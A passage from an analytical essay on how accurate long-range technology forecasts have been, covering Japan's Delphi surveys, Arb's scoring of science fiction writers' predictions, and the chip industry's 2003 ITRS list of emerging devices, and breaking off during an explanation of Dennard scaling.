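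In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, produced the most accurate forecasts, but expert forecasts included the largest number of events that happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so a reader can't correct a date by adding a few years.

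This division of labor makes sense, though the evidence for it has a weakness. Forecasters use quantitative methods when they have a series of measurements to extend, which means the technology already exists and is improving steadily. They turn to experts for the rest. Part of the difference between the methods may therefore come from how hard the questions were. A computing paradigm that nobody has yet sold has no sales or price series, so quantitative methods, which are good at predicting dates, have no data to extend.

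Predictions that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 were less accurate at twenty years than at ten. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports two reviews of them. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true as were at least weakly false. Among those for 2019, the false outnumbered the true by almost three to one.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is a concern for conditional roadmaps because they concentrate on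 effects.

### Japan's Delphi surveys

The longest record comes from Japan, which has surveyed experts about the next 30 years of technology roughly every five years since 1971. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which respondents answer the same questions again after seeing the group's first answers. One example is *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992), from the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP).

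Working groups of specialists wrote 1,149 topics, each a one-sentence description of a future achievement. For the 106 topics in information and electronics, the organizers sent out 265 questionnaires and got 187 back. They then sent the group's results to those 187 people, and 151 answered again. Respondents rated their own expertise, the importance of each topic and the obstacles to it, and said when they expected each achievement to happen in Japan.

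The wording of each topic determined what counted as it happening. "Elucidation" meant explaining a principle, "development" meant something like finishing a first prototype, "practical use" meant a first economically acceptable version, and "widespread use" meant common use. Development roughly corresponds to a laboratory demonstration and practical use to a product on sale, but none of the four terms corresponds to becoming the main supplier of AI computing.

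The published years look more precise than the answers they are based on. Respondents chose among five-year periods, and NISTEP computed the median by assuming that everyone who chose a period was spread evenly across it. Suppose 30 of 100 people expect a device by the end of 2000, 40 between 2001 and 2005, and 30 later or never. The median then falls halfway through the 2001–2005 period, so the forecast is 2003.

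About 20 years after each survey, expert panels judged which topics had come about. Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives these results:

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1976) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
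| Fourth (1986) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The usual summary, that about 70% of the topics came true, counts those that were only partly realized. In the fifth survey, only one topic in ten had fully come true after 20 years, and partly realized topics brought the total to about 70%. Computing again did better than average. In NISTEP's assessment of the first survey, 42% of the information topics were fully realized and 78% at least partly, compared with 27% and 47% for industry and resources.

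The topics changed between surveys, so the falling first column doesn't show that Japanese experts got worse at forecasting. By the Institute's classification, 24% of the first survey's topics were short-term, compared with less than 2% of the fifth's. Later surveys also included more topics about explaining principles and about widespread use. Panels find topics about widespread use hard to judge and often settle on "partly".

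The "partly realized" category is generous. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, a review from inside NISTEP, Yokoo (2011) says that it covers topics that look realized from some viewpoints but not from all. In 2009 a panel decided that Japan had partly realized "artificial intelligence technology that mimics the thought process in the brain", eight years ahead of the forecast, though few AI researchers at the time would have agreed.

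The percentages also don't measure how accurately experts predicted dates. The assessors did not compare predicted and actual years, because it is often hard to say exactly when something was realized. A topic expected in 1995 but realized in 2008 therefore counts as a success. Topics could also be counted as unrealized before they were due. The fifth survey looked ahead to 2020, but the panels assessed it in 2009, eight years before a topic forecast for 2017 was due. Yokoo reports that 20 to 30% of the topics not yet due at such assessments had already been at least partly realized.

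When panels reassessed all five surveys around 2009, older surveys had a higher share of fully realized topics, but about 30% of topics remained unrealized regardless of the survey's age. The surveys sometimes list rival technologies, so not all of their topics could have succeeded. The arrival of an alternative was a more common obstacle in computing, electronics and communications than in other fields, and explained around 30% of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys. One technology that lost out to an alternative was an optical memory card holding more than 10 gigabits, which experts had expected to be in wide use by 1997.

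The procedure also suppresses forecasts of sudden change, because respondents tend to move toward the group and the published result is the median. In the sixth survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. They had filled in the questionnaire just before Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997. If one respondent had expected cloning sooner, the median would not have shown it.

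The Institute for Future Engineering's later *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) assessed 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, which date from the 1990s. Staff searched press releases and news for evidence, sent unclear cases to a network of experts, and then held panel meetings. The share rated fully or partly realized was again about 70%. For the fifth survey, this was a recheck of earlier failures, since the 147 topics taken from it alone were ones that an earlier panel had marked as unrealized. The rules also allowed a topic with an unclear definition to be rated "partly realized" if it had come about to some extent, so vague topics had a better chance of being counted as realized than precise ones.

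### The computing topics of 1992, seen from 2026

The fifth survey's 30-year forecast period has ended, so its predicted dates can be checked. The table compares ten of its computing topics with the technology of 2026. Another judge could dispute several entries in the last column.

| Topic | Stage | Expected | What happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon memory with an access time of 1 nanosecond | Development | 2000 | Yes for the small caches on processors, no for main memory |
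| Memory chips of about 1 gigabit | Practical use | 2002 | Yes, in the early 2000s |
| Easy manufacture of patterns with lines 10 nanometers apart | Practical use | 2003 | Roughly, about 20 years late, and not easily |
| Computers faster than 10 trillion operations per second | Practical use | 2004 | Yes, in 2002, with Japan's Earth Simulator |
| Storage that writes more than 1 gigabyte per second | Practical use | 2004 | Yes, but only after 2009; now common in solid-state drives |
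| Logic circuits that switch in 1 picosecond or less | Practical use | 2005 | Not in commercial processors, whose gates take several picoseconds |
| A telephone that interprets between Japanese and English | Development | 2008 | Yes, crudely in the 2010s and much better since |
| Verification that makes large error-free programs quick to write | Advance in use | 2009 | Not in general; large programs still ship with errors |
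| "Neuro-computers" with new logical structures based on the brain | Development | 2010 | Prototypes exist; whether they qualify is a matter of opinion |
| Molecular memory storing $10^{12}$ bits per square centimeter | Development | 2015 | The density, yes, in flash memory; molecular storage only in small laboratory demonstrations |

The two clearest successes, the forecasts of the gigabit chip and the 10-trillion-operation computer, each predicted a value for a quantity that had been growing for decades. The misses are more varied. The line spacing forecast also predicted a value on an existing trend, but experts expected progress to be far faster than it was. Yokoo lists a companion topic, the use of radiation from a particle accelerator to print patterns below 10 nanometers, as unrealized in 2009 because of cost and other problems.

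Molecular memory is the most instructive entry on new paradigms. The experts specified a certain density and assumed that it would take a new kind of device, but manufacturers reached it by stacking ordinary flash cells in many layers. A forecast of the density alone, for 2015, would have been several years too early but otherwise right, while a company that had prepared for molecular memory would have prepared for the wrong technology. The first survey had a similar case, a large-capacity memory using laser holography, which NISTEP's assessors later gave as an example of a topic that failed because it was technically too difficult.

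The brain-inspired computer, by contrast, is the entry in the table closest to a new paradigm, but it is also the hardest to mark right or wrong. "New logical structures based on advanced brain functions" could describe a neuromorphic chip or, for a lenient judge, an ordinary chip running a neural network.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Much of the disagreement about futurists comes down to what to do with such cases. Let $c$ be the number of correct forecasts, $w$ the number of wrong ones and $a$ the number that are ambiguous or partly right. If a grader gives each of the last group a credit of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the score is

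$$S = \frac{c + \lambda a}{c + a + w}.$$

For the fifth Japanese survey, as assessed in 2009, the accuracy rate is 10% with $\lambda = 0$, 39% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 68% with $\lambda = 1$. Depending on the choice of $\lambda$, the same forecasts and outcomes could be reported as a failure or a success.

Karnofsky, who was co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study that shows the same effect on a smaller scale. He wanted forecasters who had thought about the future but were not famous for having been right, and chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and hired people to score them. Karnofsky's percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, though a stricter scorer would count near misses as misses.

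| Author | Correct | Ambiguous or near miss | Wrong | Score if ambiguous cases are misses | Score if left out | Score if they are hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 14 | 29 | 35% | 44% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 48 | 148 | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 7 | 41 | 28% | 32% | 39% |

These predictions have horizons of 30 years or more. Even the ranking depends on the rule, since Clarke leads Asimov under the first two and trails him under the third. The choice of rule matters more for small groups of predictions. Asimov's most impressive figure is for difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, where Karnofsky counts 83% as correct, based on five right and one wrong. This leaves out four ambiguous cases, and counting them as misses would lower the figure to 50%.

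Dates are again the weak point, because most of the predictions had no clear date and Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. People also disagree about individual scores. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this as incorrect, which surprised a reader who commented on Karnofsky's essay. The reader has a point, since Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 12 years later.

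In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models extract and score Asimov's predictions from a newspaper article, using a rubric like Arb's. Of ten predictions that matched Arb's, seven got the same score, and the model generally scored more harshly than Arb. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, depending on the run, so the number of predictions used to calculate a hit rate is also partly a matter of judgment.

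Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record looks impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and that people who put little effort into their predictions were still right often enough for long-range forecasts to deserve attention. He accepts that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident but reasonably rejects the claim that they had nothing useful to say. A list of bold predictions of which 45% come true is useful to someone who can prepare for all of them, but much less useful to someone who has to pick one, because the list doesn't show which predictions are right.

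It is harder to establish whether the predictions were bold. Arb asked its scorers to estimate how far each one departed from the conventional wisdom of its day, but they did this decades later, when it is difficult to ignore how things turned out.

### Why past exercises teach so little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from such studies but largely gave up. His main complaint is that the forecasts are imprecise. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled it in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Precise forecasts can be hard to check as well. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the sources have no figures for exactly that year, and what counts as a city is debatable.

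Nobody asked a group of ordinary educated people in 1967 what they thought of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, so we can't tell how much the two experts added. If such a group would have got 40 right, the experts' 45 would show little benefit from five years of work at a research institute. We can calculate how well a random guesser would do on a question with fixed answers, such as whether a party will keep its majority, but not on a forecast like "pervasive business use of computers". Fye and colleagues still constructed a baseline of this kind, as did Mullins (2018) in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a follow-up commissioned by Muehlhauser that aimed to check at least 400 forecasts. Muehlhauser found neither baseline convincing.

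Forecasters rarely said how sure they were, which rules out calculating a Brier score. They also had little reason to try hard, since most of the exercises Muehlhauser looked at had no plan to check the forecasts. Japan is an exception, although its panels checked only whether the predicted events happened, not when. Because nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, a study that finds one method more accurate than another can't show that the method caused the difference.

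His last reason is that old exercises may not resemble the forecasts people need now. The best-designed research, by the American psychologist Philip Tetlock, avoids most of the other problems. But the results Tetlock published in 2005 were mostly for horizons of up to five years, and the questions were about elections, economic growth and defense spending. These have base rates, which are how often similar things happened before. It isn't obvious what the base rate would be for a computer that works with light.

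These objections undermine the exact percentages more than the comparisons within each study. Albright's judges may have been too strict or too lenient, but they applied the same scale to computers as to medicine. Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than average in Albright's study, Kott and Perconti's, Fye and colleagues', and the Japanese assessments, so the difference is probably real. But it doesn't show that new paradigms can be forecast as accurately, because almost all the computing developments these forecasters got right used CMOS.

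### The defense that foresight is not meant to be right

Many professional futurists would say that scoring forecasts misses the point. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article by a futurist for colleagues, describes the standard reply to a client who asks about past accuracy. The reply is that forecasts are tools for stimulating thought, that nobody can get a complex future right, and that a futurist's real job is to lay out a range of possibilities and then monitor which way events are moving. Some clients accept this, but others still ask how accurate the forecasts have been.

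The defense is partly right, because listing ten weak signals isn't the same as predicting ten revolutions. But anyone who sells a scan still claims that its readers will notice important changes earlier than they otherwise would. If most of the signals come to nothing, or the list omits the changes that mattered, that claim is false and the scan has distracted the client paying for it.

Firetail's *Looking back from the horizon* is a rare attempt by a consultancy to check its own past foresight work. Firetail repeats that the point of foresight is not to be right, but adds that without looking back it is "a trade with no feedback", in which people can work for years without learning whether they are any good. It reviewed its 2014 scan on British international development organizations and its 2015 scan on the chemical sciences, and sorted the signals by whether they had become megatrends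 or trends, or had faded or reversed. A few had become defining trends, Firetail had underestimated several, and one or two had faded.

That record can't be taken at face value, though it appears excellent, with very few false alarms. Firetail chose the scans and judged the outcomes itself, by what it calls a qualitative reading. The original reports flagged signals without saying how far each would go, so Firetail reconstructed its expectations ten years later, knowing the results. For the chemical sciences, it revisited six signals from a scan that looked ahead to 2030, which is still in the future. The article also ends by offering the company's services.

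Firetail is candid about most of this, and most of its competitors have published less. But its review starts from the signals on its own list, so it would miss any important change that Firetail never flagged, and it can't produce a bad result for the scan as a whole. To test the defense properly, a scanning organization would have to record what it expected each signal to lead to, and by when, at the time of the scan. It would also have to keep the signals it rejected and have someone else list what actually changed.

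## What became of the devices on the chip industry's watch lists?

In 2003 the chip industry's roadmap, the ITRS, included a long chapter in which specialists named the emerging devices they were watching, scored many of them and estimated when the new memory devices would be available. Later editions gave reasons for dropping or adding entries. The specialists fixed the 2003 list before anyone knew the results, so 23 years later it can serve as a rough natural experiment. Without a comparison group of unlisted devices, it can show how often listed devices succeeded but not whether being listed helped them.

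### Who wrote the list and how they scored it

Semiconductor industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan sponsored the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Volunteers from companies, universities and research institutes wrote its chapter on emerging devices. They chose which memory and logic devices to include largely by counting recent journal papers, so devices that were popular in laboratories were more likely to be listed.

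The 2003 ITRS had 22 entries: five improvements to the CMOS transistor, six memories, seven new logic devices and four architectures. The working group scored only the memories and logic devices. On each of eight criteria, including performance, energy efficiency, reliability and compatibility with CMOS factories, a device got marks from 1 to 3 for potential ($p_i$, measured against the CMOS expected around 2016) and for risk ($r_i$, with 3 the lowest risk). The total was

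$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{8} p_i\, r_i,$$

which could range from 8 to 72. Multiplying the marks is harder on long shots than adding them, since a 3 and a 1 then earn fewer points than two 2s. Three of the criteria (architecture, manufacturing and operating temperature) also rewarded a device for resembling CMOS.

### Improvements to the silicon transistor

The improvements on the list were meant to make transistors switch faster or leak less current as engineers shortened the channel, the strip of silicon that the gate controls.

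To make strained silicon, manufacturers stretch or squeeze the crystal so that charge moves through it more easily. The working group expected this to cut switching delay by 15 to 20%, and Intel was selling such chips by early 2004. The prediction deserves little credit, because companies had already announced the technique when the chapter came out.

Ultra-thin bodies reduce leakage by removing the deep silicon through which current can leak beyond the gate's reach, and multiple gates reduce it by controlling the channel from two or more sides. Chipmakers chose multiple gates for the fastest chips. Intel introduced fin-shaped multi-gate transistors in 2012, and Nvidia's AI chips have used them since 2016. Samsung began producing transistors with the gate all the way around the channel in 2022, 32 years after the laboratory version that the ITRS cited. Thin-body chips found a smaller market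 in low-power electronics.

The remaining two improvements did less well. Transistors with metal sources and drains, the main form of "source/drain engineering" on the list, never reached mainstream production. "Quasi-ballistic" transistors, in which electrons cross the channel with few collisions, are hard to judge because every short transistor is ballistic to some degree.

The working group got one date exactly right. It wrote that high-performance chips would need a new insulating material under the gate in 2007, and Intel introduced one that November. Chip companies helped write the roadmap, so the prediction was partly a plan.

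### Three of the six memories reached the market

Phase-change memory uses a pulse of current to heat a spot of glassy material, which settles into either a crystal that conducts well or a disordered state that conducts badly. Resistance-change memory switches a thin insulating layer between high and low resistance. Nano-floating-gate memory is a variant of flash that stores charge on many separate silicon dots, so one leak does not empty the whole cell. All three went on sale and found uses in microcontrollers, the small processors inside cars and appliances.

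Phase-change memory briefly got further. In 2017 Intel began selling Optane memory for use in data centers, and outside analysts identified it as phase-change memory. Intel announced in 2022 that it would wind the business down.

Floating-body memory, which stores a bit as extra charge in the body of a single transistor without a capacitor, had the highest score of all 13 devices. The ITRS forecast it for about 2006. AMD and Hynix bought licenses, but it never went into volume production. The 2003 chapter had already identified a serious weakness: the cell holds its charge for less time as it shrinks. Molecular and single-electron memories never got beyond laboratory research.

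Counting journal papers would have been a poor way to predict which memories would succeed. Between January 2001 and June 2003, journals published 61 papers on nano-floating-gate memory, 43 on molecular memory and 40 on single-electron memory, but only three each on phase-change and resistance-change memory. Phase-change memory had so few partly because the basic research dated from the 1960s and 1970s and the technology was already in development.

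### Six of the seven logic devices did not

Rapid single flux quantum (RSFQ) logic stores a bit as the presence or absence of one quantum of magnetic flux in a superconducting ring. It was the only new logic device on the 2003 list with a working 8-bit microprocessor, but it needed cooling to about 5 kelvin, and the working group expected only niche use. The 2005 ITRS dropped it because it was "in production" for a few specialized applications outside the roadmap's scope.

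The other six each lacked something that a logic circuit needs:

- Resonant tunneling devices switch very fast, but the current in the on state was only about ten times the current in the off state. Designers of digital CMOS circuits want a ratio of 100,000.
- Single-electron transistors pass electrons one at a time. Stray charges upset them, and each gate could drive only one other gate.
- Quantum cellular automata have no wires between their cells, because electrons in one cell push those in the next into position. The electronic version ran at 0.1 hertz or less in experiments, at under a tenth of a degree above absolute zero.
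- Spin transistors control current through the magnetic orientation of electrons. The demonstrated type passed on about a thousandth of its input current, so it could not amplify a signal.
- Molecular devices switch when a molecule changes shape or charge, but researchers struggled to attach reliable electrical contacts.
- Carbon nanotubes and nanowires, which the ITRS called "1D structures", make good single transistors, but researchers could not produce them uniformly.

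By 2005 researchers could make batches in which over 90% of the nanotubes were semiconducting. But if exactly 90% are, only about 27 in a million circuits that need all 100 of their tubes to be semiconducting will work ($0.9^{100}$). A team at MIT built a 16-bit nanotube processor in 2019, but nobody sells nanotube logic chips.

The gap between projected and measured speed was a useful warning. The ITRS projected that nanotube circuits would run at 30 gigahertz, more than 100 million times the 220 hertz of the fastest nanotube oscillator in its table. For RSFQ, it projected 250 to 800 gigahertz, 12 to 40 times the measured 20 gigahertz.

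Devices based on new physics did much better in memory than in logic, probably because a memory cell has to do less. It only has to stay in one of two states until an ordinary transistor reads it, so manufacturers can add it to a CMOS chip. A logic device has to drive the next one in a chain without the signal fading. For example, the working group warned in 2003 that many of the results reported from molecular experiments came from metal filaments growing between the electrodes, not from the molecules. Yet the 2005 edition included such filaments among the working principles of resistance-change memory.

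### Architectures are harder to mark

Quantum computing had by far the most papers in the chapter, 976 in about three years. The working group saw "no known path" to machines with more than a few qubits. That was too pessimistic, since IBM announced a chip with more than 1,000 qubits in 2023. Such machines still have no established use in AI.

The working group suggested biologically inspired computing, which had 12 papers, for recognizing speech, text and images and for finding patterns in large amounts of noisy data. AI now does this work, but with neural networks running on ordinary digital chips. Chips that imitate the brain more closely are sold for small markets, and Intel sold an analog neural-network chip as early as about 1990.

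Defect-tolerant computing was meant to make reliable machines from unreliable parts. According to the ITRS, a chip could work with a tenth of its devices dead if it could find and avoid them, but $10^{12}$ devices would then do the work of only $10^8$. Nobody builds such chips, but manufacturers routinely switch off faulty sections of large processors, including AI chips, so the entry could count as a success by a lenient standard. The fourth entry, cellular arrays, covered both quantum cellular automata, which failed, and networks of simple analog cells, which appeared in a few specialist cameras.

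### The whole list

The working group listed every device in this table in 2003. The scores are totals calculated from its published marks. Some dates depend on what counts as a first demonstration or product and could move by a few years.

| Entry | Score | First demonstration | First product | Stage reached by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strained channels | – | 1992 | 2004 | Main supplier, within CMOS |
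| Ultra-thin bodies | – | About 2000 | Mid-2010s | Product on sale |
| Multiple gates | – | 1989 | 2012 | Main supplier, within CMOS |
| Source/drain engineering | – | 1968 | None as listed | Laboratory demonstration |
| Quasi-ballistic transistors | – | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Floating-body memory | 58 | 2001 | None | Laboratory demonstration |
| Nano-floating-gate memory | 53 | About 1995 | About 2010 | Product on sale |
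| Phase-change memory | 50 | 1968 | About 2008 | Product on sale |
| Resistance-change memory | 48 | 2000 for the listed oxides | 2013 | Product on sale |
| Molecular memory | 32 | About 2000 | None | Laboratory demonstration |
| Single-electron memory | 19 | 1993 | None | Laboratory demonstration |
| Nanotubes and nanowires | 42 | 1998 | None | Laboratory demonstration |
| RSFQ | 37 | Mid-1980s | By 2005 | Product on sale, niche |
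| Resonant tunneling | 34 | 1974 | None for logic | Laboratory demonstration |
| Molecular logic | 25 | 1999, disputed | None | Laboratory demonstration |
| Spin transistor | 25 | 1995 | None | Laboratory demonstration |
| Single-electron transistor | 20 | 1987 | None for logic | Laboratory demonstration |
| Quantum cellular automata | 19 | 1997 | None | Laboratory demonstration |
| Cellular arrays | – | About 1990 | Specialist cameras only | Unclear |
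| Defect-tolerant computing | – | 1990s | Only in a mild form | Unclear |
| Biologically inspired computing | – | 1980s | About 1990 | Product on sale |
| Quantum computing | – | 1995 | Late 2010s | Product on sale |

Nine of the 22 entries went on sale, ten did not and three are unclear.

| Class | Entries | On sale | Unclear | Not on sale | Part of most AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS improvements | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
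| Memories | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Logic devices | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Architectures | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 13 new memory and logic devices became a main part of AI computing, which is the most relevant base rate for someone looking for a new computing paradigm. The chance of success for such a device may still be above zero. If each had an independent chance $p$, the probability of no success among 13 would be $(1-p)^{13}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 21%. For the seven logic devices alone, the limit is about 35%. All the devices faced the same rival, so their outcomes were not really independent, and the evidence is weaker than even these wide limits suggest.

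The time from first demonstration to first product can be estimated for eight of the nine entries that went on sale. (Biologically inspired chips were already on sale before 2003.) It ranged from 12 to about 40 years, with a median of about 17. These figures understate the typical time to market because they leave out devices that have not yet gone on sale, such as the resonant tunneling diode, which is 52 years old, and the single-electron transistor, which is 39.

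Seven of these eight entries were on sale within about 12 years of the 2003 list, and the eighth, quantum computers, took roughly 15. Nearly all the products that arrived had been in laboratories for years when the list appeared, but a planner with a ten-year horizon could not have predicted a product from a laboratory demonstration alone.

### Did the scores pick the winners?

The scores predicted surprisingly well which devices would go on sale. Four of the 13 scored devices went on sale and nine did not, which makes 36 possible pairs of one that did and one that didn't. The device that went on sale had the higher score in 31 of those pairs, compared with an average of 18 for a random ranking. No device that scored below 37 went on sale.

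Ranking the devices by potential alone puts the successful one first in 25 of the 36 pairs, and ranking them by risk alone does so in 32. The experts' view of how many obstacles remained was therefore more informative than their view of how good the device would be, but only because of RSFQ, which they rated low in both potential and risk. If its niche sales don't count as success, each ranking gets 26 of 30 pairs right.

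Even so, it is unfortunate that the working group stopped scoring risk in 2005 and polled its members on potential alone. By that measure, only nanotubes and nanowires looked very promising among the new logic devices, and the group called for research to find better devices.

A bias in the method could also explain the scores. Three of the eight criteria rewarded similarity to CMOS, which favored devices that existing factories could make. The method might have given a low score to a very different technology that was going to succeed, but the list contains no such case to test this.

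The dates for the memories are harder to judge. The ITRS expected phase-change and floating-body memory in about 2006 and resistance-change memory in about 2010. Two of these arrived two to three years late, and the third never arrived. For the other three memories, the ITRS gave only a lower limit, such as "later than 2010" for molecular memory. A forecast like that remains true even if the device never arrives. For logic devices it gave only an expected order, and RSFQ, which was first in that order, was the only one to arrive.

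### The estimates for 2016

The 2003 chapter also estimated the speed, size, energy use and cost of eight technologies in 2016. Its estimates for CMOS were too optimistic about size, speed and cost. It predicted that the smallest transistor gates would be 8 nanometers long, but those in Intel's leading chips in 2016 were about 20 nanometers. It also predicted far higher clock speeds than engineers achieved. Its lowest cost estimate was $10^{-11}$ dollars per logic gate. A phone processor of 2016 had around 3 billion transistors, so if it cost $25 to make, each transistor cost about $8 \times 10^{-9}$ dollars, hundreds of times the estimate for a whole gate.

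The ITRS size estimate for plastic electronics was far too pessimistic. It put features at 100 micrometers or more, but the flexible phone screens of 2016 used transistors with channels a few micrometers long. The estimate for superconducting logic was better, since the Josephson junctions that researchers were making around 2016 fell within its range of 0.3 to 1 micrometer.

Some of the numbers could not have been right even in 2003. The table gave plastic transistors the same switching energy as CMOS, $4 \times 10^{-18}$ joules, while the text said that they typically ran at 10 volts. If the energy is roughly $QV$, the charge moved is

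$$Q = \frac{4 \times 10^{-18}}{10} = 4 \times 10^{-19}\ \text{coulombs},$$

or about two and a half electrons, for a device the width of a human hair. The human brain, included for comparison, supposedly used $3 \times 10^{-25}$ joules per operation. But the same chapter put the brain's power at 15 to 30 watts and its processing rate at $10^{16}$ bits per second, which works out at about $2 \times 10^{-15}$ joules per bit, billions of times more.

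Other estimates were impossible to check. For quantum, optical and biologically inspired computing, the working group used an "effective" time, meaning how fast a conventional device would have to be to do the same job. This gave optical computing a minimum time of $10^{-16}$ seconds, less than a tenth of one oscillation of visible light. The group called these numbers initial estimates meant to start a discussion. It reprinted them almost unchanged in 2005, but replaced the figure for the brain's energy use with "unknown".

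### What later editions dropped, kept and added

Removal from the list could mark either progress or failure. In 2005 the working group removed phase-change memory and floating-body memory because both had become "mature", and RSFQ because it was in production. It removed single-electron memory and electronic quantum cellular automata because they suited no application. Maturity, as the group judged it, did not always lead to a commercial product, since only phase-change memory of the two "mature" memories went on sale.

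In 2005 the group added ferroelectric transistor memory, polymer memory and ferromagnetic logic. It also began listing memory with an engineered tunnel barrier separately, rather than as a kind of nano-floating-gate memory.

The 2011 ITRS had 18 entries for logic and information processing, up from seven in 2003, but none of the original seven had become a general replacement for CMOS. The detailed assessments no longer covered resonant tunneling, single-electron or molecular logic. Nanotubes, nanowires and spin transistors remained, and new entries included tunnel transistors, graphene ribbons and devices that compute with waves of magnetization. Molecular memory was the only memory entry from 2003 still listed under its own name, though resistance-change memory was now part of a broader category called redox memory.

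This edition also judged carbon-based electronics, STT-MRAM (the magnetic memory) and redox memory likely to be ready for manufacture within five to ten years, between 2016 and 2021. Both memories were ready in that time, and small companies were selling early versions within about two years, but carbon-based electronics were not ready. Memory again did better than logic, though there are only three cases here.

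The ITRS published its last edition in 2015, and its successor, the IRDS, took over the list. Nanotube and spin transistors were still on it in 2015, 2018 and 2023, two decades after the first chapter. Superconducting logic returned in 2018 in a new IRDS chapter on cryogenic electronics and quantum information. A dropped entry can therefore return, and an entry may stay for 20 years simply because researchers continue to study it.

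### Did only the improvements arrive?

The only two entries on the list that reached the main supply of AI computing, strained channels and multiple gates, are improvements to CMOS rather than replacements for it. This pattern does not fully hold for the earlier step of getting a product on sale. Phase-change and resistance-change memory, which use new physics, reached customers, while floating-body memory, which used an ordinary type of silicon transistor, did not. Transistors with compound-semiconductor channels, which the ITRS listed as a possible improvement in 2003 and was still assessing in 2011, have not entered mainstream logic chips either.

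A better rule may be that a device succeeds if manufacturers can add it to a CMOS chip without changing much else. The improvements were also more mature when the working group listed them. Strained silicon was about a year from the market, while the experiments on molecular logic were still disputed. A fair comparison would need improvements and replacements of the same maturity, and the list has too few of either.

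In 2003, the working group wrote that none of the technologies then under study had a real chance of replacing CMOS. One reason was a calculation by some of its members that any switch based on moving electric charge could be at most five to ten times smaller than the CMOS transistors expected by 2018, and heat would limit how densely engineers could pack such switches anyway. So small a gain would hardly justify building a completely new industry. The group therefore urged researchers to look for devices that represent information by something other than charge, such as spin. More than 20 years later, none of the technologies it reviewed has replaced CMOS, and the search for alternatives to charge has not produced a general-purpose logic chip.

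### "Many of these concepts likely will not mature"

It would be unfair to treat the list's 22 entries as 22 predictions, or to call it a failure on that basis. The list stated in 2003 that its main goal was to stimulate invention and research, that including a device did not mean endorsing it, and that many of the concepts would probably not mature. It also noted that very few memory research options had ever led to practical devices.

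The reply is more convincing for the list than for the scores. The same chapter said that its assessment of potential and risk could help companies decide where to invest, and a company that used it that way would have treated a score of 58 for floating-body memory as a forecast. The base rate, meaning the share of listed devices that reached the market, also does not depend on what the authors intended.

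It is much harder to find out whether the list stimulated useful research, because many of the devices already had active research communities. The authors also never said how many entries they expected to fail beyond "many", which could mean five of the 22 or 20 of them, so the actual result can't show whether they judged the odds correctly.

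## Which changes in computing did the watch lists miss?

Around 2005, processors almost stopped getting faster at running a single sequence of instructions. After 2012, graphics chips became the standard hardware for AI. Both changes shaped AI hardware more than any of the new memory and logic devices on the ITRS's 2003 list, but neither was on it, because the list was meant for new devices and architectures. Other people foresaw parts of both changes, in one case 30 years ahead.

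### How shrinking made chips faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. Their paper, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), concerned devices about a micrometer across, but the industry followed its rules for some 30 years.

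Etiemble goes through the rules for one generation of chips, in which lengths shrink to 0.7 of their old value. Each transistor then takes up half the area ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7, and because signals have less far to travel, the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The switching power of one transistor is proportional to $CV^2F$, so it changes by a factor of

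$$0.7 \times 0.7^2 \times \frac{1}{0.7} = 0.49.$$

Under Dennard scaling, a transistor's power and area fall together as it shrinks, so power per unit of area stays constant. A chip of the same size could then hold twice as many transistors, run them 40% faster and get no hotter.

The voltage has to keep falling for this to work, and leakage prevented that. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, $V_T$. Below the threshold the current shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero, so a transistor that is nominally off still leaks:

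$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_T/S}$$

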